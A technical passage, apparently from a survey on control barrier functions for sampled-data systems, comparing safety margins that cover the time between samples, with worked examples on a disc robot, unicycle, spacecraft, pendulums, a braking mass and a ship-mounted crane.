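Let η be a bound on how strongly h can curve downwards during the hold. That is, η is at least zero and the second derivative of h is never below −η, for any reachable state and any available action. The condition uses the decay rate α = γ/T and the margin ν = Tη/2:

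dh/dt ≥ −(γ/T)h(x_k) + Tη/2 at the sample

The proof takes two integrations. After τ seconds of the hold, dh/dt has fallen by at most ητ from its value at the sample. Integrating once more gives

h(x(t_k + τ)) ≥ h(x_k) + τ(dh/dt at the sample) − ητ²/2

Putting the condition into the middle term and collecting terms gives

h(x(t_k + τ)) ≥ (1 − γτ/T)h(x_k) + (η/2)τ(T − τ)

If the hold starts in a safe state, neither term on the right can be negative for τ between 0 and T and γ at most 1, so h stays at or above zero throughout the hold. At τ = T the last term vanishes and the inequality becomes the discrete-time condition, h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1−γ)h(x_k). A filter with this margin therefore also enforces that condition, using a constraint that is linear in the action.

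Breeden and colleagues prove that the second-derivative margin is at most half the linear one. The factor of one half comes from integration, because the loss of speed builds up gradually over the hold. The margin is often even smaller because it has no l_α term and upward curvature does not increase it.

That missing term also explains why the physical margins scale differently. All four controller margins shrink in proportion to T once T is small. With the second-derivative margin, the decay rate γ/T also grows as T shrinks, so the physical margin is

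ν/α = T²η/(2γ)

which is proportional to T². The linear margin gains much less from a steep decay rate. If l_h is the Lipschitz constant of h, then l_α = αl_h, and the physical margin is

l₁TΔ/α = l₂TΔ/α + l_hTΔ

A larger α reduces the first part but not the second, which bounds how much h can change in one hold. The exponential and reachable-set margins have a similar lower limit. Shortening the sample period tenfold therefore shrinks the physical margin about tenfold for these methods at short periods, and a hundredfold for the second-derivative margin.

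### The unit disc by hand

Consider again the robot that sets its own velocity and has to stay inside a disc of radius 1 metre, with h = 1 − |q|². Its top speed is 2 metres per second and T is 0.1 seconds. While it holds a velocity v, the second derivative of h is −2|v|², which is never below −8. So η = 8 and

ν = 0.1 × 8 / 2 = 0.4

On the boundary the condition becomes −2q·v ≥ 0.4, so the robot must move inwards at 0.2 metres per second or more. If its total speed is 2 metres per second, then after one hold

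|q + Tv|² = 1 − 0.04 + 0.04 = 1

and it is exactly on the boundary again. Without the margin, the same robot drifted to a radius of 1.183 metres when α was 1 per second.

The margin is sized for top speed, so it is larger than necessary when the robot moves more slowly. At 1 metre per second, curvature lowers h by only 0.01 per hold, while the margin compensates for 0.04. If the constraint stays active, the robot settles at h = 0.3, a radius of 0.84 metres. Raising α to 10 per second, which makes γ equal to 1, increases this radius to 0.985 metres.

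The other margins need more constants. L_g h is −2q, so l_g is 2 and l₂ is 4. From the edge, the robot can reach a radius of 1.2 metres in one hold, where the slope of h is 2.4, so l_α is 2.4α. The results are:

| Margin | ν for α = 1 | ν/α | ν for α = 10 | ν/α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.57 | 1.57 | 6.89 | 0.69 |
| Linear | 1.28 | 1.28 | 5.60 | 0.56 |
| Reachable-set | 1.24 | 1.24 | 5.20 | 0.52 |
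| Second-derivative | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

In this disc h is never greater than 1. With α = 1, the exponential, linear and reachable-set margins all exceed 1, so their filters require the robot to move inwards wherever it is. L_g h is zero at the centre, so no action satisfies the condition there. A steeper decay rate makes these filters usable, but they still keep the robot out of about half the range of h.

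With a sample period of 0.01 seconds and γ = 1, the second-derivative margin makes a layer only 0.0004 wide in h unreachable. With the reachable-set margin, the layer is at least 0.0404 wide for any linear decay rate.

### A unicycle and a spacecraft

Breeden and colleagues compared the margins in two simulations with a sample period of 0.1 seconds. In one, a unicycle drives around an obstacle of radius 10, with a speed of up to 5 and a turning rate of up to 0.25 in either direction. Its h is roughly the distance to the obstacle, reduced when the unicycle faces the obstacle. In the other, a spacecraft turns an instrument to a new direction while keeping it at least 36 degrees away from an object such as the sun. The actions are angular accelerations, and the designers also limited the angular velocity because the global margins would otherwise be infinite.

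The global controller margins were:

| Margin | Unicycle | Spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.316 × 10⁵⁰ | 14.20 |
| Linear | 570.3 | 2.946 |
| Reachable-set | 0.6908 | 0.8815 |
| Second-derivative | 0.1319 | 0.1194 |

The first entry is enormous because the exponent in the formula, l₂T, is about 114. The unicycle's state moves at a speed of about 5, so a linear margin of 570.3 means that l₁ is about 1,140, and l₂ makes up nearly all of l₁.

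The simulations used α = 1 for the exponential, linear and reachable-set margins, and γ = 1 for the second-derivative margin. With α = 1, a unicycle 50 units from the obstacle would have to increase h at a rate of about 520 to satisfy the global linear condition, although its top speed is 5. In the simulations, the unicycle turned away from its target with the exponential, global linear and local linear margins. It reached the target with the reachable-set and second-derivative margins.

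With the global exponential, linear and reachable-set margins, the spacecraft drifted away from its target because the quadratic program could not satisfy the condition. For example, when the spacecraft is at rest, dh/dt is zero for every action because of how h depends on angular velocity, so the condition reduces to h ≥ ν. The greatest h at rest is 1.81, when the instrument points directly away from the sun. This is below the linear margin of 2.946, so with that margin no action satisfies the condition in any resting state. With the reachable-set margin, no action satisfies it at rest when the instrument points within about 94 degrees of the sun.

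The physical margins show how close each method could let the machine come to the boundary. They are the lowest values that any allowed decay function could approach, so the depths in the simulations with α = 1 were greater:

| Margin | Unicycle, T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 | T = 0.001 | Spacecraft, T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 | T = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 0.010 | 9.8 | 0.23 | 0.021 |
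| Linear | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Reachable-set | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.0053 | 0.81 | 0.082 | 0.0082 |
| Second-derivative | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

The preprint and the published version have the same values in both tables, including two that do not fit the formulas. One exponential entry is given as 10⁴², but the other exponential entries imply about 1.2 × 10⁴⁷. The spacecraft's physical margin is given as 0.013, but its controller margin of 0.1194 implies 0.012. Neither error affects the comparison. The published version omits the proofs but adds computing times and the reason for the spacecraft's failures.

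In a further test, the unicycle had to drive between two obstacles through a corridor 0.3 units wide, where it was never more than 0.15 units from the nearer obstacle. The second-derivative margin's layer of 0.013 leaves room to pass, and the unicycle got through with both the global and local versions. It stopped when using the local reachable-set margin, the best of the other margins.

The controller margin alone is a poor guide to how close a machine can get to the boundary of the safe set. For the spacecraft, the global second-derivative margin was larger than the local linear and reachable-set margins along the path, but it still allowed the instrument to point closer to the sun because the steeper decay rate offset the larger margin ν.

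Local margins require a maximisation at every sample. In MATLAB on a 3.5-gigahertz computer, this took 18 to 28 milliseconds of each 100-millisecond sample period for the unicycle and 45 to 71 milliseconds for the spacecraft. The designer calculates each global margin only once, which took less than a minute. The spacecraft's exact reachable states were too hard to compute online, so Breeden and colleagues used a ball that contains them, which keeps the guarantee but may increase the margin.

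*Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* uses the local second-derivative margin on models of a turning vehicle and a multirotor aircraft. The filter runs every 50 milliseconds with a decay rate of 19.98 per second, just under the limit of 1/T = 20. Calculating the margin and solving the program took a median of 2 to 9 milliseconds. The filter found a solution at every step and kept h positive in every simulated run. With the better of two barrier functions, the vehicle passed the obstacle at a median distance of about a millimetre, so the margin added almost no clearance.

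That filter has no general guarantee of finding a solution. On the boundary αh is zero however large α is, so some available action must raise h at a rate of at least ν. A designer can demand this reserve when constructing the barrier function, but the certified safe set then shrinks. (If every safe state has such a reserve, Breeden and colleagues prove that a short enough sample period guarantees a solution.)

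### Strengthening the action

Bahati and colleagues, who treat the hold as a disturbance, leave the constraint alone and change the action instead. They start from a controller k_nom that would satisfy the continuous condition if it ran continuously, such as a standard safety filter, and add a push:

k(x) = k_nom(x) + (1/ε) L_g h(x)ᵀ

The vector L_g h(x)ᵀ is the direction in which the action raises h fastest, and a smaller ε gives a stronger push. During a hold, both parts of the action become out of date, including the push. With e as the displacement from the last sample, L_k as the Lipschitz constant of k_nom and M as that of L_g h, they show that near the boundary

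dh/dt ≥ −αh + ‖L_g h‖ [μ/ε − (L_k + M/ε)‖e‖]

where μ is a lower bound on the norm of L_g h there. If the state moves no faster than B, then ‖e‖ is at most BT, and the bracket stays positive as long as

T < μ / (B(εL_k + M))

The machine then never leaves the original safe set, whereas the practical-safety bound allowed a small breach. Reducing ε eventually stops helping, because a stronger push also makes the machine move faster, which increases B.

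For example, a policy might drive the robot in circles around the centre of the disc, at 2 metres per second on the edge and proportionally slower inside. Its L_k is 2, and on the edge μ and M are also 2. At T = 0.1 seconds the theorem requires an ε of about 3.8 or less, which adds an inward velocity of at least about 0.53 metres per second at the edge. By exact calculation, about 0.2 metres per second is enough for one hold starting at the edge.

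The push also acts where the robot is in no danger. Halfway to the centre, it still adds 0.26 metres per second. A filter with a margin in its constraint, by contrast, changes the nominal action only when that action violates the constraint. The theory assumes that the motors can deliver the combined action.

This first result ensures safety by controlling behavior near the boundary. Bahati and colleagues obtain a barrier condition throughout the safe set by loosening the decay function from α to (1+c)α and using the fact that h is well above zero in the interior. This adds a second limit on T. Their printed formula for this limit omits B, although the derivation includes it. They concede that the constants are hard to find in practice and that the resulting sample periods are very conservative. To avoid calculating the constants, they also propose monitoring the barrier condition and updating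 the action only when the condition is about to fail.

In the cruise-control simulation with ε = 2.5, the car still left the safe set at lower sampling frequencies but stayed inside at higher ones. The event-triggered version kept the car safe with less frequent updates.

The dependence on L_k is a serious drawback for learned policies, because a neural network's Lipschitz constant can be very large and hard to bound tightly, and a filter that jumps has no finite constant. The margins in the constraint do not depend on the policy, because they cover every available action. Shaw Cortez and colleagues note that a held action needs only to be bounded for their proof to work.

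### Following a backup controller through the hold

Every method so far starts from a function h whose safe set the machine can stay in. Finding such an h is difficult for nonlinear machines, so Singletary and colleagues define the set by simulation. The designer supplies a backup controller and a small region known to be safe, for instance around a stable resting state. A state belongs to the larger safe set if the machine, starting there under the backup controller, would satisfy the original constraint for a fixed time and end in the small region.

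The simulation updates the backup's action once per sample period and holds it in between, as the real machine would. A machine that follows the backup from any state in the set therefore stays safe between samples too.

The filter limits how fast the proposed action may reduce h at points along the simulated backup trajectory, but does not normally apply the backup action itself. To compute this limit, it calculates how a small change in the current state would affect later states. With n state variables, it runs simulations from n+1 slightly different starting states over each sample period and combines the results with the chain rule. This limit remains an affine constraint on the action.

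To keep the state safe between samples, the filter must satisfy the constraint from every state that the machine could reach before the next sample. Simulating a set of states is numerically difficult, so the method relies on incremental stability. In an incrementally stable system, two trajectories that receive the same actions do not move further apart. The filter can therefore simulate one trajectory and assume that the others stay within a set of fixed size around it. Errors in the measured state make this set larger.

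A Segway is not incrementally stable. Singletary and colleagues add an inner feedback loop that makes it incrementally stable where the motor has enough capacity. Their proof treats this loop as continuous, although on a real machine it would also run at a finite rate.

The same simulation handles a known delay before a chosen action takes effect. If the delay is three sample periods, the controller stores the last three actions, uses them to predict the state in which the new action will start, and applies the constraint there. The theory assumes that the delay is a whole number of sample periods, but other delays can be rounded if the set that allows for state uncertainty is enlarged to cover the rounding error. That set must also cover prediction errors. The machine must stay safe by itself until the first action takes effect.

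Near the edge of the safe set, there may be no action that satisfies the constraint for every reachable state. The controller can then apply the backup action, which keeps the machine in the set. A filter that uses one of the earlier margins has no such fallback unless the designer provides one.

In the simulation, the Segway had to stay within half a metre of the origin while a filter estimated its state from noisy sensors. At 40 updates per second, it stayed in range even without the allowance for the hold. Without that allowance, it left the range at 20 updates per second and also when the delay was 30 milliseconds. The robust constraint kept it in range in both cases. The program enforced the constraint only at the ten points of the backup trajectory closest to the boundary, which is less than the theorem requires.

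### What the designer must know, and what happens if it is wrong

All of these methods need a model of the dynamics, but they use it differently:

| Method | What the designer must know |
|---|---|
| Exponential and linear margins | Lipschitz constants of L_f h, L_g h and α(h), the greatest speed of the state and the largest action |
| Reachable-set margin | A set containing every state reachable in one hold, and the terms of the condition on that set |
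| Second-derivative margin | The same set, and how strongly h can curve downwards on it |
| Strengthened action | The greatest speed, Lipschitz constants of the controller and of L_g h, and a lower bound on L_g h near the boundary |
| Backup controller | A model accurate enough to simulate, a backup that reaches a known safe region, the delay and a bound on state errors |

An overestimated constant makes the machine more cautious or leaves the filter without a solution. An underestimate removes the guarantee, but the machine may stay safe if the margin was larger than necessary. For the robot in the disc with α = 1, the linear margin is 1.28, while the second-derivative proof shows that 0.4 is enough, so an estimate three times too low would still be safe.

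The second-derivative margin has less slack. If the designer uses a bound η̂ that is below the true η, the proof gives

h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1−γ)h(x_k) − T²(η − η̂)/2

and h at the samples can sink to −T²(η − η̂)/(2γ), provided that η remains a valid bound outside the safe set. Suppose the designer of the disc robot assumes a top speed of 1 metre per second instead of 2. Then η̂ is 2 instead of 8, and the robot can settle at h = −0.3 when γ is 0.1, which is 14 centimetres outside the disc. With γ = 1, the same mistake takes it only 1.5 centimetres outside.

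*Power System CBFs* (2026) shows that, for barriers of higher relative degree, the bound on the breach is still proportional to the sample period without a margin. The proof for Singletary and colleagues' method does not limit the breach if the prediction error is larger than the designer allowed for.

Designers often estimate these constants without proving them. Shaw Cortez and colleagues prove that a large enough margin exists but treat it as a tuning parameter in their proposed controller. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* finds η by a numerical search from several starting points. The search can miss the true maximum, so the filter adds a small allowance to the result, but the bound is still not certified.

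Model errors and disturbances need separate allowances. Shaw Cortez and colleagues subtract one constant from h and another from the function that the filter constrains. Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed (2023), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, add bounds for disturbances and measurement errors, and their simulated wheeled robot avoids the obstacle despite both. Usevitch and Panagou (2021), in *Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints*, consider groups of machines with unsynchronized clocks, where some machines try to cause a violation. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) extends Lipschitz bounds on the hold to matrix barriers. Each allowance enlarges the total margin and so adds to the caution that Taylor and colleagues criticize in methods that cover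 the whole hold.

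## Conditions on the predicted next state

A filter can constrain a prediction of the next sampled state instead of tightening the condition on the derivative. The discrete-time condition already does this, but its guarantee assumes an exact prediction, which designers rarely have for nonlinear machines. The machine may therefore be outside the safe set at the next sample even though the filter predicted a safe state. It may also leave the set and return between two samples. Taylor and colleagues account only for the prediction error. Zero-order control barrier functions, a later method, add a margin for the time between samples.

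### How accurate the prediction has to be

Taylor and colleagues call a prediction method one-step consistent if the predicted next state is never further from the real one than

Tρ(T)

where ρ is an increasing function that shrinks to zero as T does. An error proportional to T alone would not be good enough. Halving the sample period would halve the error in each hold but double the number of holds, so errors could build up just as fast. The factor ρ(T) makes the error per second shrink too.

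Suppose the pendulum with dω/dt = sin θ + u starts 1 radian from upright and moves outwards at 2 radians per second with no torque. For a hold of 0.1 seconds, a forward Euler step predicts an angle 0.0044 radians too small. For a hold of 0.05 seconds, the error is 0.0011 radians, a quarter as much. The midpoint method's errors for the same two holds are about 0.0002 and 0.00002 radians.

All the Runge–Kutta methods that Taylor and colleagues consider are one-step consistent, whatever the number of stages, on any closed and bounded region where f and g are Lipschitz continuous and the actions stay below a fixed limit as T shrinks. The prediction uses the same constant action as the machine, so its error comes only from evaluating f and g at states that differ from the machine's. All the predicted and actual states lie within a distance proportional to T of the starting state, so the rates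 of change differ by at most an amount proportional to T, and the error over the whole hold is at most proportional to T².

### Why a slightly larger set is invariant

For a linear decay rate the argument is short. Let M be the Lipschitz constant of h. A prediction error of Tρ(T) lowers h by at most MTρ(T), so the condition on the predicted state gives

h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − αT)h(x_k) − MTρ(T)

for the real one. Outside the safe set, the first term moves h back towards zero by αT|h| in each hold. Recovery and error balance at

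h = −Mρ(T)/α

The factor T cancels, and the remaining breach goes to zero as ρ(T) does. With a forward Euler prediction, the breach is proportional to T, as it is for the continuous condition in the disc example. A more accurate prediction makes it shrink faster as T decreases. The curvature of h does not add to the breach, because the filter evaluates h itself at the predicted state.

The full theorem also covers nonlinear decay functions and lets h change with the sample period T. Taylor and colleagues call such a family sampled-data barrier functions. Each function must be positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside, and the permitted loss Tα(h) must not exceed h. One Lipschitz constant must hold for all short sample periods. At any fixed distance outside the set, h must also lie below some negative value that does not depend on T. Without this last requirement,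 a designer could multiply h by T, and a value just below zero would no longer mean that the state is close to the safe set. A twice continuously differentiable h that does not change with T meets this requirement if the safe set is closed and bounded and the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary.

Let R be the maximum distance outside the safe set that the designer will tolerate. Choose a depth ε such that every state with h ≥ −ε lies within R/2 of the safe set. According to the theorem, if T is short enough, a machine that starts with h ≥ −ε still satisfies this condition at every later sample. The proof has three cases, depending on where the current state lies.

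Inside the safe set, the condition keeps the predicted h at or above zero. The real h can be lower by at most MTρ(T), which is less than ε when T is short enough.

At points outside the set but within ε/(2M) of it, h is at least −ε/2. The condition keeps the predicted h from falling any lower, and when T is short enough, the actual h is at most ε/2 below the predicted value.

Further out, where h is below some fixed negative value −c, the predicted h must rise by at least T|α(−c)|. The error can cancel at most MTρ(T) of this rise. Both amounts contain the factor T, so the real h cannot fall when Mρ(T) is below |α(−c)|.

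This is practical safety, and it applies only to the sampled states. The theorem guarantees that a short enough sample period exists but does not give its length. To calculate one for a given R, a designer needs M, ρ and c, which may be no easier to find than the constants that determine the margins on the derivative.

### Pendulums at eleven sample periods

Taylor and colleagues tested the filter on their single and double pendulums at eleven sample periods each, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. The single pendulum had three safe sets:

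| Safe set | Prediction | Policy before filtering | Starting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipse in angle and velocity | Forward Euler | Cancels gravity and steers upright | 500 |
| Angle within 1 radian of upright | Midpoint | No torque | 1,681 |
| Angle at or above −0.1 radians | Midpoint | No torque | 1,681 |

For the double pendulum, the two joint angles had to stay inside a disc of radius 1 radian. The runs started from 500 states with joint velocities of up to 1 radian per second, again with a midpoint prediction and no torque from the policy. The improvement at short sample periods appeared in all four cases, as expected from the theorem.

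The second safe set in the table also shows how far a pendulum can exceed the limit between samples. For the pendulums that start at 1 radian and move outwards at 5 radians per second, the nearest torque that satisfies the condition brings the predicted angle back to exactly 1 radian at the next sample. The breach is close to zero at that sample, but it reaches ωT/4 halfway through the hold. That is 0.06 radians, or 3.6 degrees, for a sample period of 0.05 seconds, and about 36 degrees for 0.5 seconds.

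This takes a torque of about 2ω/T, which grows without limit as T shrinks, so these starting states violate the consistency theorem's assumption that actions are bounded. The ellipse is a better test of the theory because it also bounds the velocity.

### Whether a breach between samples matters

Taylor and colleagues consider safety only at the sample times, because covering the time between samples makes a filter conservative, and because brief breaches may not matter. They add that making the filter less conservative usually requires very fast sampling, which may be impractical and may excite dynamics that the model omits.

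Ignoring such breaches is reasonable for many machines. If the state never moves faster than B, it is always within BT/2 of its value at the nearest sample. A machine that stays within R of the safe set at the samples is then within R + BT/2 of it at all times. For the walking robot that moves 2 centimetres per hold, BT/2 is 1 centimetre.

But the nearest safe state may be on the far side of an obstacle. Every point inside a wall 10 centimetres thick is within 5 centimetres of free space, so a guarantee of staying within 5 centimetres of the safe set allows the machine to be anywhere in the wall. The drone that covers 20 centimetres between checks has a BT/2 of 10 centimetres, so practical safety at the samples allows it to be anywhere in that wall between samples, however small R is.

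A high sample rate does not always prevent breaches. Under the continuous condition, Brunke and colleagues' linear quadrotor model left its safe set even at 1,000 samples per second.

Tasks with hard contact leave even less room for error. In *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (Daş, Welch and colleagues, 2025), a crane lowers a pipe 4 centimetres wide into a tube with a 5-centimetre opening, which leaves half a centimetre of clearance on each side when the pipe is centred. The crane stands on a platform that imitates a ship's motion by moving 5 centimetres to either side once per second. At its fastest, the platform moves about 1 centimetre during one time step of the crane's planner, a thirtieth of a second, so the pipe can hit the rim in a breach that lasts for only part of a step.

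### A margin that covers the whole hold

Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, add a constant δ to the discrete-time condition:

h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1−γ)h(x_k) + δ, with δ ≥ GBT

Here G is the maximum norm of the gradient of h on the safe set, and B is the maximum speed of the state. The product GB bounds how fast h can change.

The proof works backwards from the end of the hold. If h(x_k) is at or above zero, the condition makes h(x_{k+1}) at least δ. At a time τ into the hold, T − τ seconds remain, in which h can rise by at most GB(T − τ). So

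h(x(t_k + τ)) ≥ δ − GB(T − τ) ≥ 0

for every τ from 0 to T. The next hold starts from a safe state, and the argument repeats. The robot that jumps over an obstacle between samples fails this test, because h would have to fall below zero and climb back to δ before the hold ends, which takes longer than T.

The theorem assumes that some action always satisfies the condition, which is a severe assumption near the boundary when the constraint is on the state alone. At h = 0 the condition requires h to rise by δ in one hold. The most h can change in that time is GBT, so an action can meet the condition only if it raises h at the greatest possible rate throughout the hold.

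For the mass at rest on the edge of its ellipse, with T = 0.1 seconds and accelerations of up to 2, the required rise in h is GBT = 0.6, but the best available action raises h by only about 0.00125. Tan and colleagues guarantee that a state outside the set returns to it after finitely many holds, which would require an even larger rise in each hold.

In practice the method therefore protects the smaller set where h ≥ δ/γ. If the machine starts in this set and the filter always finds an action, the machine is in the set at every later sample, so δ/γ is the physical margin at the samples. For such a start, δ = GBT/2 is enough to keep h from going negative between samples, because h is at least GBT/2 at both ends of every hold and cannot fall from there to below zero and climb back within T.

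### Why the action always appears

"Zero-order" refers both to the zero-order hold and to the absence of derivatives in the condition. The braking mass's exact distance at the next time step depends on the acceleration, although the derivative of the distance does not.

Tan and colleagues generalise this to any relative degree r. In suitable coordinates, h is the first of r quantities, each the rate of change of the one before it, and the action directly affects the last. When the action is held for T seconds, its effect reaches h, so the designer doesn't have to choose a chain of barrier functions with a decay rate for each.

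The prediction must preserve this effect, which a Runge–Kutta method does only if it has at least r stages. For the chain-shaped machines in the convexity theorem of Taylor and colleagues, r is also the number of stages that keeps the condition convex.

An action that appears in the condition may still be too weak to satisfy it, because its weight shrinks as T^r. A zero-order condition, like the discrete-time condition, therefore needs an h that leaves room to brake, or a γ small enough to make the filter intervene early.

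### Limits that depend on the action

Some limits involve the action directly. A wheeled robot on a slope tips over if it turns too sharply for its speed, and in a simple model both the speed v and the turning rate ω are actions. Tan and colleagues use

h = b/(2c) − tan φ − |vω|/(g cos φ)

where b is the robot's width, c the height of its centre of mass, φ the sideways slope and g the acceleration of gravity. A robot half a metre wide with its centre of mass half a metre up may turn at 2.45 radians per second on flat ground when it drives at 2 metres per second. On a slope with tan φ = 0.2, the limit drops to 1.44.

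Since the action jumps at each sample, this h jumps too and has no derivative there. One earlier remedy treats the action as part of the state and lets the controller set its rate of change. The zero-order condition instead compares the end of the new hold with the end of the old one:

h(x_{k+1}, u_k) ≥ (1−γ)h(x_k, u_{k−1}) + δ

The backward proof still works because the action is constant within each hold. The argument for half the margin does not, because h may be lower at the start of a new hold than at the end of the previous one. Changing the action can now raise h immediately, so it may be possible to meet the condition at the boundary.

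In simulation, the robot rolled over when it followed a path over uneven ground under its original controller. The filter kept it upright on that path, using a four-stage Runge–Kutta prediction and a general nonlinear solver. The product of v and ω makes the set of allowed actions nonconvex. The whole run took 4 seconds to compute on a laptop.

### Keeping the filter easy to solve

An option that needs less computation is to linearise the dynamics around the current state and solve the linear equations exactly over one hold interval. The predicted state is then affine in the action. With a first-order expansion of h, the filter is a quadratic program, and with a second-order expansion of a concave h, it is still a convex program.

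For the mass at rest on its ellipse, the first-order version without δ requires T²u ≥ 0. This rejects the outward push that the continuous condition accepts, but it still allows the inward push of 1 that takes the mass out of the ellipse. A second-order expansion is exact here because the dynamics are linear and h is quadratic, so it gives the correct range, from 0 to about 0.5.

All these predictions contain errors, and a guarantee of safety at every moment has to account for them. Tan and colleagues increase δ by a bound on the error in the predicted h. For four-stage Runge–Kutta, this bound is proportional to T⁵, so at short sample periods it is usually far smaller than the original δ.

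When there are no usable equations, a program can try many actions in parallel simulations and keep the best one that meets the condition. Knoedler, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sim2CBF* that such searches depend heavily on how the program samples actions and scale poorly with the number of action components. Their filter simulates a few candidate actions, interpolates linearly between the results, solves a quadratic program and blends the solution with a backup policy's action. It needs no derivatives, so the model can be a physics simulator or a world model (a neural network trained to predict an action's effects).

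The barrier value comes from simulating the backup policy. With M candidate actions and N disturbance samples, each decision takes (M + 1)N simulated trajectories. Knoedler and colleagues use the next-step condition without δ and state that it ensures safety at the prediction times but not necessarily between them. One of their tasks is to keep a robot from knocking over a box, and a box that tips past its balance point between sampling times does not recover by the next one.

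### What δ costs a braking mass

In the other simulation by Tan and colleagues, a mass starts 10 metres from a wall and moves towards it at 2 metres per second. Its acceleration can be up to 10 metres per second squared in either direction, and T is 0.1 seconds. The policy never brakes. They report that the mass stays safe with h equal to the distance and δ = 0.01, with a quadratic h, and with a high-order discrete-time barrier used for comparison.

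The caption gives the decay parameter as 1, presumably a rate per second, which makes γ = 0.1. The mass then starts to brake 2 metres from the wall, at 2 metres per second squared, and settles δ/γ = 10 centimetres away. If γ were 1, the filter would let the mass coast until it was 20 centimetres from the wall. One hold later the mass would be 1 centimetre away at 1.8 metres per second, and even full braking would take it 15 centimetres past the wall.

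The theorem requires a δ at least 20 times larger than this, because G is 1 and the mass starts at 2 metres per second, which makes GBT at least 0.2. (The formula also counts acceleration as part of the state's speed, which gives about 1.02, but the proof needs only a bound on how fast h changes.) The run was safe anyway because the mass never turned back during a hold. Within each hold, its distance was smallest at the end, where the condition applies, so the simulation does not test the margin.

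With δ = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, the mass would have to stay 2 metres from the wall. Sampling faster would not reduce this distance if α stayed at 1 per second, because δ and γ would shrink together. If γ is fixed instead, the layer shrinks in proportion to T, whereas the physical margin of Breeden and colleagues, which is based on the second derivative, shrinks with T². But a larger γ also delays braking.

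The two approaches compare as follows:

| | Sampled-data barrier function | Zero-order barrier function |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Samples stay within any chosen distance of the safe set if T is short enough | The state is safe at every moment if the filter always finds an action |
| Model | A one-step consistent prediction | A prediction with a known error bound, plus G and B |
| Convexity | For chain-shaped dynamics, a suitable h and the right number of stages | After linearising, if the expansion of h is linear or concave |
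| Safe states lost | None, but the state may stray outside | A layer of depth δ/γ |
| Closest approach of the mass (γ = 0.1) | Up to the wall | 2 metres |

For the mass both predictions are exact, so the entire 2 metres comes from the worst-case margin.

### A smaller margin, tested on a crane

The constant GBT assumes the steepest gradient and the highest speed everywhere. Daş and colleagues replace it with the largest possible gap between the value of h that the nominal model predicts for the end of the hold and the lowest value h actually takes during the hold. This gap depends on the current state and covers disturbances, model errors and the time between samples together. If the predicted h is at least as large as the gap, the actual h never falls below zero.

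The crane's computer cannot calculate this gap exactly, because the disturbance is unknown and the action is not yet chosen. It samples states from a ball around the measured state, simulates each one with the previous action at several moments of the hold, and uses the most restrictive result. This loses the strict guarantee, since the worst state or moment may lie between the samples and the new action may differ from the previous one. The published optimisation problem also appears to contain a sign error. It minimises δ, but its constraints limit δ only from above, so it would return zero whenever it had a solution.

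In the hardware test, a planner with a one-second horizon was commanded to lower the pipe into the moving tube. The system violated the safety limit under the plain constraint h ≥ 0 but not under the robust condition. Simulations gave the same result. Daş and colleagues say that zero-order barriers had not been tested on hardware before.

It is hard to tell from the test how much of the improvement came from covering the time between samples, because the robust condition also limits how fast h may fall and allows for errors in the measurements and the model. In the simulations, the assumed error in the payload's position alone was up to 3 centimetres along each axis, six times the clearance of a centred pipe.

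## Bounds on the step size, and steps of variable length

A margin for the time between samples grows with the sample period. If the period is too long, the filter requires h to rise faster than any available action can raise it, and the quadratic program has no solution. The safety guarantee then no longer holds, because it assumes that the filter finds an action at every sample. Breeden and colleagues give a limit on the sample period that keeps the program solvable with their second-derivative margin.

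### How long a step may be

Their theorem assumes that every safe state has an available action with

dh/dt ≥ −Γh + m

for some positive rate Γ and some positive reserve m. In other words, some action always beats the continuous condition of rate Γ by at least m. Let M be a bound on how strongly h can curve downwards under any available action. If

T ≤ min(γ/Γ, 2m/M)

then every safe state has an action that satisfies the filter's condition, dh/dt ≥ −(γ/T)h + Tη/2.

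For the proof, replace η with its upper bound M, so that the filter requires at most −(γ/T)h + TM/2. The assumed action achieves at least −Γh + m, which exceeds this requirement by

(γ/T − Γ)h + (m − TM/2)

In a safe state h is at least zero, so the first term cannot be negative if T ≤ γ/Γ. The second cannot be negative if T ≤ 2m/M. The margin then keeps the machine safe until the next sample, where the same argument applies, so the filter always has a solution.

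(Breeden and colleagues take M over the safe set only. The local bound η also covers states outside it that a bad action could reach during the hold, so M should cover those too.)

For the robot that moves at up to 2 metres per second inside a disc of radius 1 metre, M is 8. At a distance r from the centre, the robot can raise h at a rate of 4r by driving straight inwards. The reserve m is therefore the smallest value of 4r + Γ(1 − r²), which is Γ when Γ is at most 4. T can then be at most the smaller of γ/Γ and Γ/4. With γ = 1, the best choice is Γ = 2, which allows sample periods up to 0.5 seconds. With γ = 0.1, the longest period is about 0.16 seconds.

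These limits are exact for this filter. At the centre of the disc, dh/dt is zero for every velocity, but the filter requires it to be positive if the sample period is any longer than the limit. A robot standing still at the centre would stay safe indefinitely, but the filter rejects even that action because its margin always allows for top speed, whatever the chosen velocity. Safe actions may therefore still exist when the sample period exceeds the limit.

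### When there is no reserve

If m is zero and M is positive, the theorem does not allow any sample period. Consider a boundary state where the best action only keeps h constant. The filter requires h to rise there at Tη/2, which is positive for every T if η is, so sampling faster never makes the program solvable. (If M is also zero, as for the robot that sets its own velocity and drives at a flat wall, only T ≤ γ/Γ remains.)

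Machines driven by forces often have no reserve. The mass at rest on the edge of its ellipse cannot change h to first order. With h = d − v²/(2a), full braking can only keep h constant. The spacecraft that Breeden and colleagues simulated also has no reserve when at rest on the boundary, so the theorem does not cover it. The filter presumably worked in that simulation because the spacecraft never came to rest right beside the boundary.

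A different h can supply the reserve. Let the mass accelerate at up to 2 in either direction, and tilt the ellipse:

h = 1 − p² − pv − v²

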